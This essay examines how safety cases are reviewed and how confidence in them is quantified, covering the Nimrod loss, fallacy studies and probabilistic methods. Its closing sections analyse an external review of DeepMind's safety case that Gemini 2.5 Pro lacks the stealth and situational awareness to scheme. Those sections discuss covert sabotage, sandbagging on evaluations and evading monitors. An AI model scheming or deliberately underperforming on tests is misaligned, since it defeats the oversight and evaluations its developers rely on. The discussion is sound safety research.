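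The case is much better evidence that the process does not reliably correct mistakes. Three organisations could have found the fire hazard, and each had some reason to think that another had dealt with it. QinetiQ had read none of the reports, so it would presumably have signed whatever BAE Systems had written. Its signature therefore gave the ministry no information about the aircraft, even though QinetiQ was a separate organisation with the title of independent adviser.

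Wilkinson complained that Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he considered a seriously flawed version of the method. One disaster cannot show how often reviews fail. But Haddon-Cave did not think Nimrod was unique, and listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, including that auditors looked at the process instead of the substance. A former railway inspector had told Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors there also tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

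In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them. He believed that a careful one would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry to bring the work in-house, shorten the documents, give operators and maintainers a major role, and use the name "risk case" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In-house writers would probably get more of the facts right, since they could ask the crews. But they would also be less independent of the people who want the aircraft to fly, so someone else would still have to challenge them.

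### Fallacies in real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight looked for faulty reasoning in three industrial safety cases. They judged the frequency of logical fallacies to be significant, and sorted the errors into a taxonomy that engineers could use to find and remove them. Rushby reported that different reviewers had noticed different fallacies in these same three cases.

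The study partly answers the objection, because outsiders found errors by reading the safety cases, without having to accept anyone's word about the systems. But these errors had survived whatever checks the documents had already been through, and more probably remained. Three safety cases are too few to estimate how common fallacies are elsewhere. A fallacy shows only that an argument fails to support its conclusion, and the system may still be safe for reasons the authors explained badly.

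The study and Nimrod together suggest that reviewers often don't do checks they could do. *Probative Blindness*, a series of historical case studies, deals with a related problem, in which well-meaning engineers do safety work that fails to make people's beliefs about a system's safety more accurate. A long safety case can have this effect on the people who write it, because the effort may make them more confident.

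### Comparing regimes

Researchers have not established that industries with safety cases have fewer accidents. Such evidence would be a reason to place some trust in reviewers' acceptance even if nobody could explain how the reviews worked. Leveson wrote in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for the claim and thought North Sea data did not support it. But the published series he cited began only in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore safety case regime, so it cannot show what changed when the regime began.

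In 2014 Leveson argued that the industries with the best safety records, such as civil aviation, use prescriptive regulation. Whether civil aviation also uses safety cases depends on how they are defined. Ladkin counts the documents that aircraft manufacturers submit for certification as a safety case, and generally a good one except for the software. The Military Aviation Authority also considers that commercial aviation uses the principles of safety cases, with manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each making a separate argument about their own part. Aviation's good record could therefore be used to argue for or against safety cases.

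National comparisons are also hard to interpret. In the same discussion, Ladkin mentioned an article in which the head of the US Chemical Safety Board said Europe had a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Leveson replied that Britain's unusually good safety record began at least a century before safety cases, when Britain was the first country to act against steam engine explosions. Countries also differ in technology, politics and mix of industries, any of which could affect accident rates more than the form of regulation does.

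Disasters are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that an offshore installation has a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and that safety cases would halve it. A country with 100 installations would have a 37% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if it did not use safety cases, and a 61% chance if it did. A decade without a disaster would be unsurprising in either case. Minor injuries are common enough to count, but Wilkinson warns that they don't correlate with major accidents, so reviewers can't count injuries instead.

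Most of the remaining evidence is about what people think. The Vectra review of the British regime, quoted by Wilkinson, listed better control of hazards among the perceived benefits. Views were mixed on whether safety cases improved a company's safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. Habli and colleagues describe a later study by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), who reviewed the literature and interviewed people about their experience. They identified seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organise information better. Practitioners were often positive, but they were reporting on their own work, and little of the literature was systematic or empirical. If Leveson is right about confirmation bias, the people who write safety cases are also the most likely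 to overrate them.

Habli and two colleagues concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. All three worked at York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to be hostile to it. They pointed out that almost no safety activity has good evidence behind it, and that the useful question is whether, where and how safety cases work better than the alternatives. Comparing them with doing nothing would be uninformative, because they certainly have some effect, even if it is only to use money that could have paid for other safety work.

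They outlined a study that could help. Teams developing aircraft software would use one or more of three approaches:

- a structured safety case in Goal Structuring Notation
- a detailed hazard log that shows every risk is low or tolerable
- the records that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires.

Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether the engineers now better understood how their software could contribute to a hazard. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues suggested that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to an ordinary wheel-braking system but might reduce accidents with software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They admitted such a study would be expensive and thought companies would be unlikely to pay for the same safety work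 twice. They thought detailed case studies inside real projects would be more practical.

A study like this would measure whether safety cases improve systems, but the objection is about whether outsiders can learn anything from a safety case's acceptance. Researchers could test that more easily by planting known errors in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. They would not need to wait five years or rely on accidents. The experiment could also compare reviewers who see only the document with reviewers who can inspect the system.

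### What is left of the argument

The evidence supports a weaker version of the objection:

1. A safety case can win acceptance through persuasion alone if its reviewers do not carry out independent checks.
2. Its conclusion depends on judgements, and so does any set of rules that might replace it.
3. Reviewers can check many of the facts behind these judgements, but cannot confirm that a hazard list is complete or settle how much risk is acceptable.
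4. Mistakes are likely to survive unless someone has the expertise, access, time and independence to challenge them.
5. So acceptance gives outsiders little assurance unless they know what the reviewers checked and what those checks could have found.

The original third premise changes most. It is false as a general claim, because people who looked at a Nimrod or read its maintenance records could have refuted central claims in its safety case. It still applies to missing hazards and to values. The fourth premise holds only as a warning about what happens without effective challenge, since Leveson's own team and the readers in the fallacy study both corrected mistakes that others had missed.

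Leveson and Wilkinson could probably both accept this version, but they would still disagree about what a country should do if it doesn't yet have enough capable reviewers. Wilkinson treats a strong regulator as part of the method, so a country that adopts safety cases must also build that regulator. Leveson expects governments to adopt safety cases but never pay for the reviewers, in which case a company could write a persuasive safety case without anyone inspecting the aircraft.

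## Whether confidence in the argument can be measured

Reviewers who accept a safety case rarely believe every claim in it completely. Confidence in a claim is the degree of belief that the argument and evidence justify, and researchers have tried since the 1990s to express it as a probability. A reviewer could compare that probability with a threshold agreed in advance, instead of deciding whether the safety case sounds convincing. A developer could use it to see which doubts matter most and when more work would add little.

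### What the number would mean

Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated within the claim, though the two are easy to confuse. Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. If a forecaster's predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. The infusion pump's safety case claims that the clamp fails at most once in 10,000 openings, and a reviewer might be 95% confident that this claim is true.

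Bloomfield (2024) gives a formula that combines the two kinds of probability:

expected failure probability = (confidence × claimed probability) + (doubt × worst plausible probability)

Suppose the reviewer thinks the clamp could fail as often as once in 100 openings if the claim is wrong. The expected failure probability is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 1,700. This is about six times the claimed rate, and more than four-fifths of the total comes from the 5% chance that the claim is wrong. When a claimed failure rate is very low, the chance that the argument is wrong can easily matter more than the rate itself.

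### Seven claims that must all hold

If several independent claims must all be true, confidence in the whole argument is the product of the confidences in each claim. Seven claims at 95% each give 0.95⁷, or about 70%. To reach 95% overall, each of the seven would need about 99.3%, and with 100 claims, each would need about 99.95%.

Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with a small part of a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse. The claim is that an AI company could respond to a new kind of AI-enabled attack within seven days. Monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five, and the company would take the model offline within one more. The calculation needs seven numbers: three for the pieces of evidence, three for the warrants linking each piece to its claim, and one for the assumption that the steps follow each other without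 delay.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, includes two methods for calculating overall confidence in an argument. The product method multiplies the individual confidence figures. The sum of doubts method subtracts each figure from 100% to get a doubt, adds up the doubts, and subtracts the total from 100%. In one trial of both methods, each figure had to be about 99.3% to reach 95% overall. With lower figures, chosen only for illustration, the product method gave 20%, and the sum of doubts method gave zero because the doubts came to more than 100%.

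Real claims are often related. In this example, the same team and budget might support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, so one staffing problem could affect all three. If seven claims at 95% were always either all true or all false, the overall confidence would be 95% instead of the 70% for independent claims. Adding up the doubts gives 65%, the lowest the overall confidence can be however the claims are related. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this method, but the lower bound holds without it. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can conclude only that the overall confidence is between 65% and 95%.

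Alternative lines of argument can raise confidence, because only one of them has to be sound. If two unrelated arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. If a single mistake has a 5% chance of ruining both, that chance falls to about 95%. Shared causes of error make a backup argument less valuable, although they raise the chance that all the claims hold in an argument that needs every one of them.

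Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because writing down a hidden assumption adds another number below 100% and lowers the total, even though the doubt was already there. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues consider ad hoc and subjective. The later *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that treats subclaims differently according to how independent and diverse they are. This should give more realistic totals, but someone still has to decide how independent the subclaims are.

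### Bayesian networks and belief functions

A Bayesian network can represent claims that only partly depend on each other. For each claim, the analyst states how likely it is to be true for every combination of true and false subclaims. With a single subclaim S, the probability of the claim C is:

P(C) = P(C if S is true) × P(S) + P(C if S is false) × P(not S)

An analyst has to make an awkward estimate of how likely the pump is to be safe if the clamp does not work as claimed. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra subclaim, reaching 1,024 for ten, so most methods use weights or simplified rules instead of a separate estimate for each combination.

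Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. The analyst divides 100% between belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and uncertainty. Someone who has seen no evidence about the clamp would put everything under uncertainty. Someone who has read two good test reports that contradict each other might put 45% on true, 45% on false and 10% on uncertainty. An ordinary probability could be 50% for both people, which would hide the difference. The analyst then uses fixed rules to combine the three values for each claim, working from the evidence up to the top claim.

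### The NASA study

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), written for NASA, examined 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or closely related methods, and one used weighted averages. The usual evidence for a technique was an example in which it gave a plausible answer.

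Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could and then changed the facts. They kept the original weights and rules wherever possible, so that a technique's supporters could not blame a bad result on poor choices. Nine of the 12 techniques gave implausible answers. Of the other three, two had no worked example that could be replicated, and the third had an example that was unsuitable for this kind of test.

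One of the Bayesian networks assessed an argument that a system was safe because its engineers had eliminated two hazards. The original example assumed 85% confidence that the hazard list was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only that number:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

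Even if an analyst had been almost certain that the hazard list had gaps, the network would still have rated the system as probably safe. The three results lie on a straight line that starts at 86.4%, so the network's other inputs would have produced that much confidence even if the list were certainly incomplete. Some systems with incomplete hazard lists are safe, but the 86.4% came from the network's settings, and a reader who saw only the final 89.5% would probably have attributed most of that confidence to the hazard analysis.

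A Dempster-Shafer technique had a different fault, because its result depended on how finely engineers divided the hazards. Graydon and Holloway gave it an argument about 21 hazards, with strong evidence against the claim that engineers had eliminated one of them. The technique still put 76.5% belief in the safety claim. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the belief fell to 7.9%. Engineers divide hazards partly according to taste, so the division should not decide whether a system looks safe.

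The counterexamples do not show how often the techniques mislead people in normal use. A technique that fails in extreme cases might still be more accurate than an unaided reviewer, but the supporters had little evidence of this. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed sample arguments, and the technique's results differed from their answers by about as much as the students' own answers differed when they repeated an assessment. But the researchers had used the same answers to set up the technique. For another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that it would make assessments more accurate, but this shows only what they expected.

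### Attempts to repair the methods

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, attributed some of the bad results to the confidence that networks assign to a conclusion when its premises are false. Their method calculates a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion by counting only the cases where all the premises are true. If one premise is that the hazard list is complete, and confidence in that premise is 0.1%, the lower limit cannot exceed 0.1%. The method behaved as they expected on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples. This fixes known faults, but it does not establish that the method's numbers are accurate for other safety cases.

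In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) try to make the warrants explicit. They use subjective logic, which also divides opinions into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and assign each link in the argument an opinion about how well the premise supports the conclusion. In their small example, complete belief in every piece of evidence produced only 86% belief in the top claim, because the links were uncertain. Their rules for combining separate claims and evidence assume independence, which they acknowledge is often false, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model.

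Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, look for weaknesses shared by several pieces of evidence. They label each piece with details such as who produced it, who approved it, when, and with what equipment. A program then lowers confidence in all the evidence linked to one person or instrument, and recalculates confidence in the top claim. In a sample safety case for a train control system, the program flagged that one person had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. The same person had approved nearly all the verification reports, and lowering confidence in those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%.

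That seems a more dependable use of numbers than a final score. Hobbs and colleagues treat the confidence levels as rough starting points and look only at how much they change. From the result, an outside reviewer also knows to check whether the approver read the reports.

### What a run of successful tests can show

Test results are the most promising source of numbers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in each trial. The chance that it survives n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

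(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the pump's clamp opens 30,000 times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000.

The same rule makes it almost impossible to rule out very rare failures by testing. Showing that an aircraft meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours would take three billion hours without one. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to log those hours, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 340 years. Showing that AI meets Clymer and colleagues' illustrative ceiling, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment, would take about 3,000 similar deployments without a catastrophe.

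The bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the tests, not that there is a 95% chance that the claim is true. To work out how likely the claim is to be true, an assessor also needs a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the tests, and few assessors can justify a complete one.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the prior beliefs that the assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the method uses the test results to update every prior that fits those beliefs, then reports the worst answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the same idea to confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate.

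For the clamp, suppose engineers can defend only one belief from its design: they have confidence θ that it fails at most once in 100,000 openings. Call that rate a, and call the claimed limit of one in 10,000 b. The worst prior puts all the favourable belief exactly at a and all the rest just above b, where a bad clamp has the best chance of slipping through the test. After n openings without a failure, the lowest confidence that the clamp meets its limit is:

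θ(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

After 30,000 such openings, engineers who began with 50% confidence can claim 94%. Those who began with 10% can claim only 62%, and those who began with 90% can claim 99%. The conclusion that the test supports therefore depends heavily on how good the design argument was beforehand.

For an aircraft, nearly all the confidence has to come from the design argument. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that catastrophic failures occur at most once in ten billion hours, and want to claim only that they occur at most once in a billion hours. After a million hours without a failure, their worst-case confidence in that claim is still 90.0%.

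*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that when tests might not be independent and other evidence is weak, more successful tests can eventually lower conservative confidence in the software. A very long series of successes may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests were so alike that they amounted to one test repeated many times. An assessor who cannot rule out the second explanation must give it more weight as the series grows.

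### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby do not start by calculating a number for the whole safety case. They start with their question about how likely each piece of evidence would be if its claim were false. Rushby's slides give a measure for this that the statistician I. J. Good proposed:

log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)]

Evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false scores zero. A high probability that the claim is true may not mean the evidence supports it, since the assessor may have already believed the claim.

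The clamp failed once in the manufacturer's test of 20,000 openings. A clamp that just meets its limit would have about a 41% chance of failing no more than once, compared with 9% for a clamp that fails twice as often as allowed. The result is about 4.4 times as likely with the acceptable clamp. A reviewer who considered the two equally likely before the test would be 82% confident after it that the clamp meets its limit.

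But "the claim is false" covers many possible clamps. If the realistic alternative were a clamp that failed once in 1,000 openings, the same result would favour an acceptable clamp by a factor of about nine million. The reviewer has to know how clamps wear out or break to decide which kinds of bad clamp to worry about.

A second piece of evidence adds most when, even given the first, it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Repeating the bench test with the same instruments adds less than inspecting clamps that nurses have used for years. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby do not specify how strong the evidence must be, probably because the answer depends on how dangerous the system is.

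In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. Once the evidence is strong enough and the argument is logically sound, the people who wrote it and their critics look for defeaters. They aim for what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities for the whole argument only after this step, and mainly for less critical systems. They advise using the results to compare versions of an argument and find weak points, because the absolute values mean little.

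Practitioners' experience offers some support for starting with doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, 12 of whom had used defeaters. One participant's organisation had already produced safety cases for several releases of a product when it first searched for defeaters. It found about 25 problems that nobody had noticed, and roughly half were hard to fix.

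However, participants complained that they did not know when to stop looking. As with missing hazards, an unsuccessful search proves little if the reviewer doesn't know the field. People also disagree about which doubts are credible. Assurance 2.0 makes these decisions more visible, but it has no calculation to replace them.

### Where the judgement goes

All of these methods leave some judgement in their inputs, though the amount varies a great deal.

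| Method | What a reviewer can recalculate or check | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Product or sum of doubts | The total | Each confidence, and how the claims are related |
| Bayesian network | The total | How likely each claim is when its subclaims are true or false |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | The combined belief and uncertainty | Each opinion, and which rule should combine them |
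| Tests without failures | The upper bound on the failure rate | Whether the trials were independent and resembled real use |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The worst-case confidence | Which prior beliefs the evidence justifies |
| Assurance 2.0 | Whether each deductive step follows | How likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, and which doubts are credible |

Testing relies on the fewest judgements, and a reviewer can investigate them by looking at the trials. Conservative Bayesian inference adds a judgement about the design but keeps it separate, so two reviewers who disagree about that judgement can see exactly how it affects the result.

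Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer methods are much harder to review. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimated the work for a typical argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence. Even with software filling in default values for most steps, an analyst would make about 480 decisions for a Bayesian network and 735 for a Dempster-Shafer method. They estimated that this would take 14 and 26 hours, assuming an average of five minutes per decision about evidence and 30 seconds per other decision. An outside reviewer could repeat the arithmetic in seconds but would also need to examine hundreds of the analyst's opinions.

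Barrett and colleagues tried to make such opinions reproducible by asking a language model for them. They set up 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini as experts in different fields, showed them summaries of each other's estimates, and repeated this for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The panel then put the probability of one doubt, that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, at 67%. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the estimates for each doubt tested typically varied by four to seven percentage points.

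Anyone can rerun this procedure, which is an advantage over a private meeting of experts. But 50 copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, like the two pharmacists from the same school. Graydon and Holloway had already noted that a technique that always produced a "medium" confidence rating would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative.

Of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed, 13 had a negative opinion of numerical methods for measuring confidence and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system. Some feared that managers and regulators would trust a figure because it looked scientific. Others did not know how to use the result, since nobody had established whether 82% or 87% was enough to deploy a system.

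These problems matter less when a reviewer uses the numbers to compare doubts. In Barrett and colleagues' illustration, confidence in the monitoring evidence was 60%, and refuting one defeater would raise it to 85%. Under the product method, that would increase the overall figure by 42%, whatever the other six numbers are. The reviewer would still need to know whether the claims were independent, but could ignore most of the guesses and ask the company for better evidence about its monitoring.

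## An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It addressed scheming, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions. Almost a year later, outside reviewers published their attempt to find flaws in it. They had little besides published documents to work with, so their review gives a good idea of how much a reader can check without the developer's help.

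### The argument

Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that Gemini has good goals. They argued that it could not do severe harm even with bad ones:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth or lacks that awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming.

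Stealth here means the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting it runs in. The threats considered were sabotage of code, research and people's decisions.

The evidence for the safety case came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of each, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

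The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise joins two claims with "or", so only one of them has to be true. This makes the argument stronger if the doubts about each claim are unrelated. But Phuong and colleagues themselves listed a doubt that affects both. A model might fail any of these tests because the testers did not bring out its full abilities, or because it deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

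### What DeepMind has published since

Google still uses the tests but has changed what depends on them. In the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the thresholds for misalignment were exploratory and "intended for illustration only". Two months later, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated the argument for a newer model, which solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. (Elsewhere, the report gives the number of stealth tests as five.) Google set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for these results because it considered the method too new.

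Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, moved stealth and situational awareness to a new "tracked" level, meant for harm that is significant but not severe. The definition hardly changed. A model reaches the level if it has enough of both abilities that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the residual risk, considering the model's abilities, its tendencies and the company's defences. Google promises a safety case only for models that reach a critical level, so reaching the tracked level would not trigger one.

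Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely less on inability arguments as models improved, and the new framework allows for that. Researchers have also begun to test models' tendencies directly. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports more scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5, and attributes much of the sabotage in its tests to role-playing and excessive pursuit of a goal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) contains an assessment against the tracked level and a broader assessment of loss of control, whose scope and key assumptions it sets out separately.

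### What the reviewers could check

The review is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues. Six people each worked on it about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to develop. They each read the safety case alone first and wrote down their doubts, then divided up the work of testing the logic, reading the cited literature, weighing the test results and modelling the system.

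Anyone with the same documents could repeat much of this checking, so it was independent in the strict sense. For example, the reviewers compared the diagram of the argument with the text and found that the two make different claims. The claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", whereas the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming.

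The reviewers also read the two works DeepMind had cited as evidence of expert consensus that a misaligned model would need situational awareness to cause severe harm. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra supports the idea that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but does not specify how much. The other work, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes failures that require no situational awareness, such as a model exploiting flaws in its reward. Those failures are not scheming, so they count against the claim in the diagram but not against the narrower claim in the text.

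The reviewers went through the argument step by step and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. The other ten include the mismatch between diagram and text, and the possibility that a model with only one of the two abilities could still do severe harm. The reviewers recommended replacing the "or" with "and", so that DeepMind would have to show that Gemini lacks both abilities. This would make the safety case stronger, but the original logic was valid. If one ability is enough for severe harm, the first premise is false and DeepMind needs to correct it.

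The reviewers do not report rerunning any of DeepMind's tests, although DeepMind had open-sourced them and the reviewers praised it for doing so. Rerunning them would have been a strong check.

### How they replaced what was missing

Other inputs were absent from the paper. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had never produced them or had kept them private, so they made substitutes where they could.

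| What the reviewers needed | What DeepMind had published | What they used instead |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | "Incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", in another paper | Losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident |
| A model of the system | An AI model that answers prompts, with people overseeing it | Eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve work |
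| A description of the setting | "Internal deployment" | Two possible readings: DeepMind alone, or all of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees |
| A hazard analysis | A narrative account of three kinds of sabotage | Their own analysis of how the model could cause severe harm |
| Safety requirements and risk targets | None | A rating of how critical the system is, but no requirements or targets |

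The reviewers drew their definition of severe harm from New York's RAISE Act and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. DeepMind had deliberately left the threshold open, arguing that society should decide it. The reviewers replied that, until society does, a developer must at least say what scale of harm its safety case covers. They are right that nobody can test a claim about severe harm without knowing what counts. But their threshold is also a choice, and Buhl and colleagues' sketch used 1,000 deaths, ten times the reviewers' figure.

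The system model led the reviewers to one of their main criticisms, that DeepMind had tested only one of the eleven components, the language model itself. This is somewhat overstated, because by the reviewers' own account the awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to its settings and sometimes its own code. It would be fairer to say that DeepMind tested the model in a simple agent setup and did not show that this setup resembled the systems its staff use.

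To analyse hazards, the team brainstormed ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm and worked through four of them. Some could happen without a scheming model, beginning with an employee's mistake or with staff gradually losing understanding as they handed more work to AI. The team then rated criticality much as car engineers do, by how severe the harm could be, how many people and systems it could reach, and whether anyone could control it. They concluded that the system was highly critical and so needed highly rigorous evidence.

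They did not try to derive safety requirements or estimate residual risk. Readers of SMIRK's safety case could compare each test result with a published limit. DeepMind reported that Gemini solved two of eleven awareness tests, but no safety requirement sets how many would have been too many. Phuong and colleagues called their thresholds for the tests "somewhat arbitrary".

### Whether people under oversight can cause severe harm

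The argument's first premise depends on a comparison with human employees. Phuong and colleagues wrote that ordinary oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. If a company oversees an AI at least as closely, and the AI resembles a person in the ways that matter, the AI would need to be as stealthy as those people to do severe harm. In their diagram, they make a stronger claim about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". They list the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison.

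The reviewers answered with two well-known failures. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither failure required any skill at concealment, because someone already had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

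Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike's failure meets it, but that was an accident, and DeepMind's argument is mostly about deliberate, covert action.

Accidents are still relevant to deliberate harm. If a company's controls let through an honest mistake, they would probably let through the same change from someone who intended the harm, who would have to hide only their intention. But accidents are a biased sample, because companies make enormous numbers of changes and people remember the few that end in disaster. A saboteur has to know in advance which change will do great damage while looking harmless, and a list of famous accidents does not show how often people could do this.

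The CrowdStrike accident therefore refutes the sentence in DeepMind's diagram, which mentions neither intention nor stealth, but only weakens the claim in the text, which is about sabotage. It is also a fair counterexample to the top-level claim as the reviewers understood it. They believed that DeepMind had deliberately worded this claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. A model that isn't scheming could cause an accident like CrowdStrike's.

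The reviewers mention a better example in an appendix but hardly discuss it. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on unauthorised positions that one of its traders had hidden. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that he was one of the exceptionally skilled few. It would then need a way to identify such people other than by their success, or no example could count against the premise.

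Even if ordinary oversight works on people, it may not work as well on AI. DeepMind itself noted that AI can act faster than people and may have more opportunities to cause harm, and that companies have economic reasons to supervise it less. The reviewers asked for evidence of how well human reviewers and automated monitors perform in realistic adversarial trials. Such trials would be more informative than further argument about CrowdStrike because they would measure the oversight DeepMind uses.

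Barrett and Bloomfield later worked with a different team to adapt DeepMind's argument for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. In that paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), they withdrew the inherited warrant about oversight. They also found that companies buying frontier AI would benefit from a developer's safety case for the model, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently supply one.

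### How strongly the tests support the claims

The reviewers used a test from Assurance 2.0 to rate how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. The scale had five ratings, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation".

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| Gemini does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
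| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

In both halves of the argument, the reviewers were more confident in the test results than in what those results imply about a deployed model. Nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one task, in which the model must notice that a setting is preventing it from finishing its work, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could also fail these tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Most of the useful evidence about stealth came from two of the five stealth tests.

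The tests are public, so a third party can check whether nine of them follow one pattern. The ratings are much harder to check because the reviewers did not define how much evidence makes a rating "moderate" instead of "weak", and they published no estimates of how likely the results would be if each claim were false. They considered such numbers highly subjective and left them out, but the verbal ratings depend on the same estimates. Only two members of the team did this part of the work, and they found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

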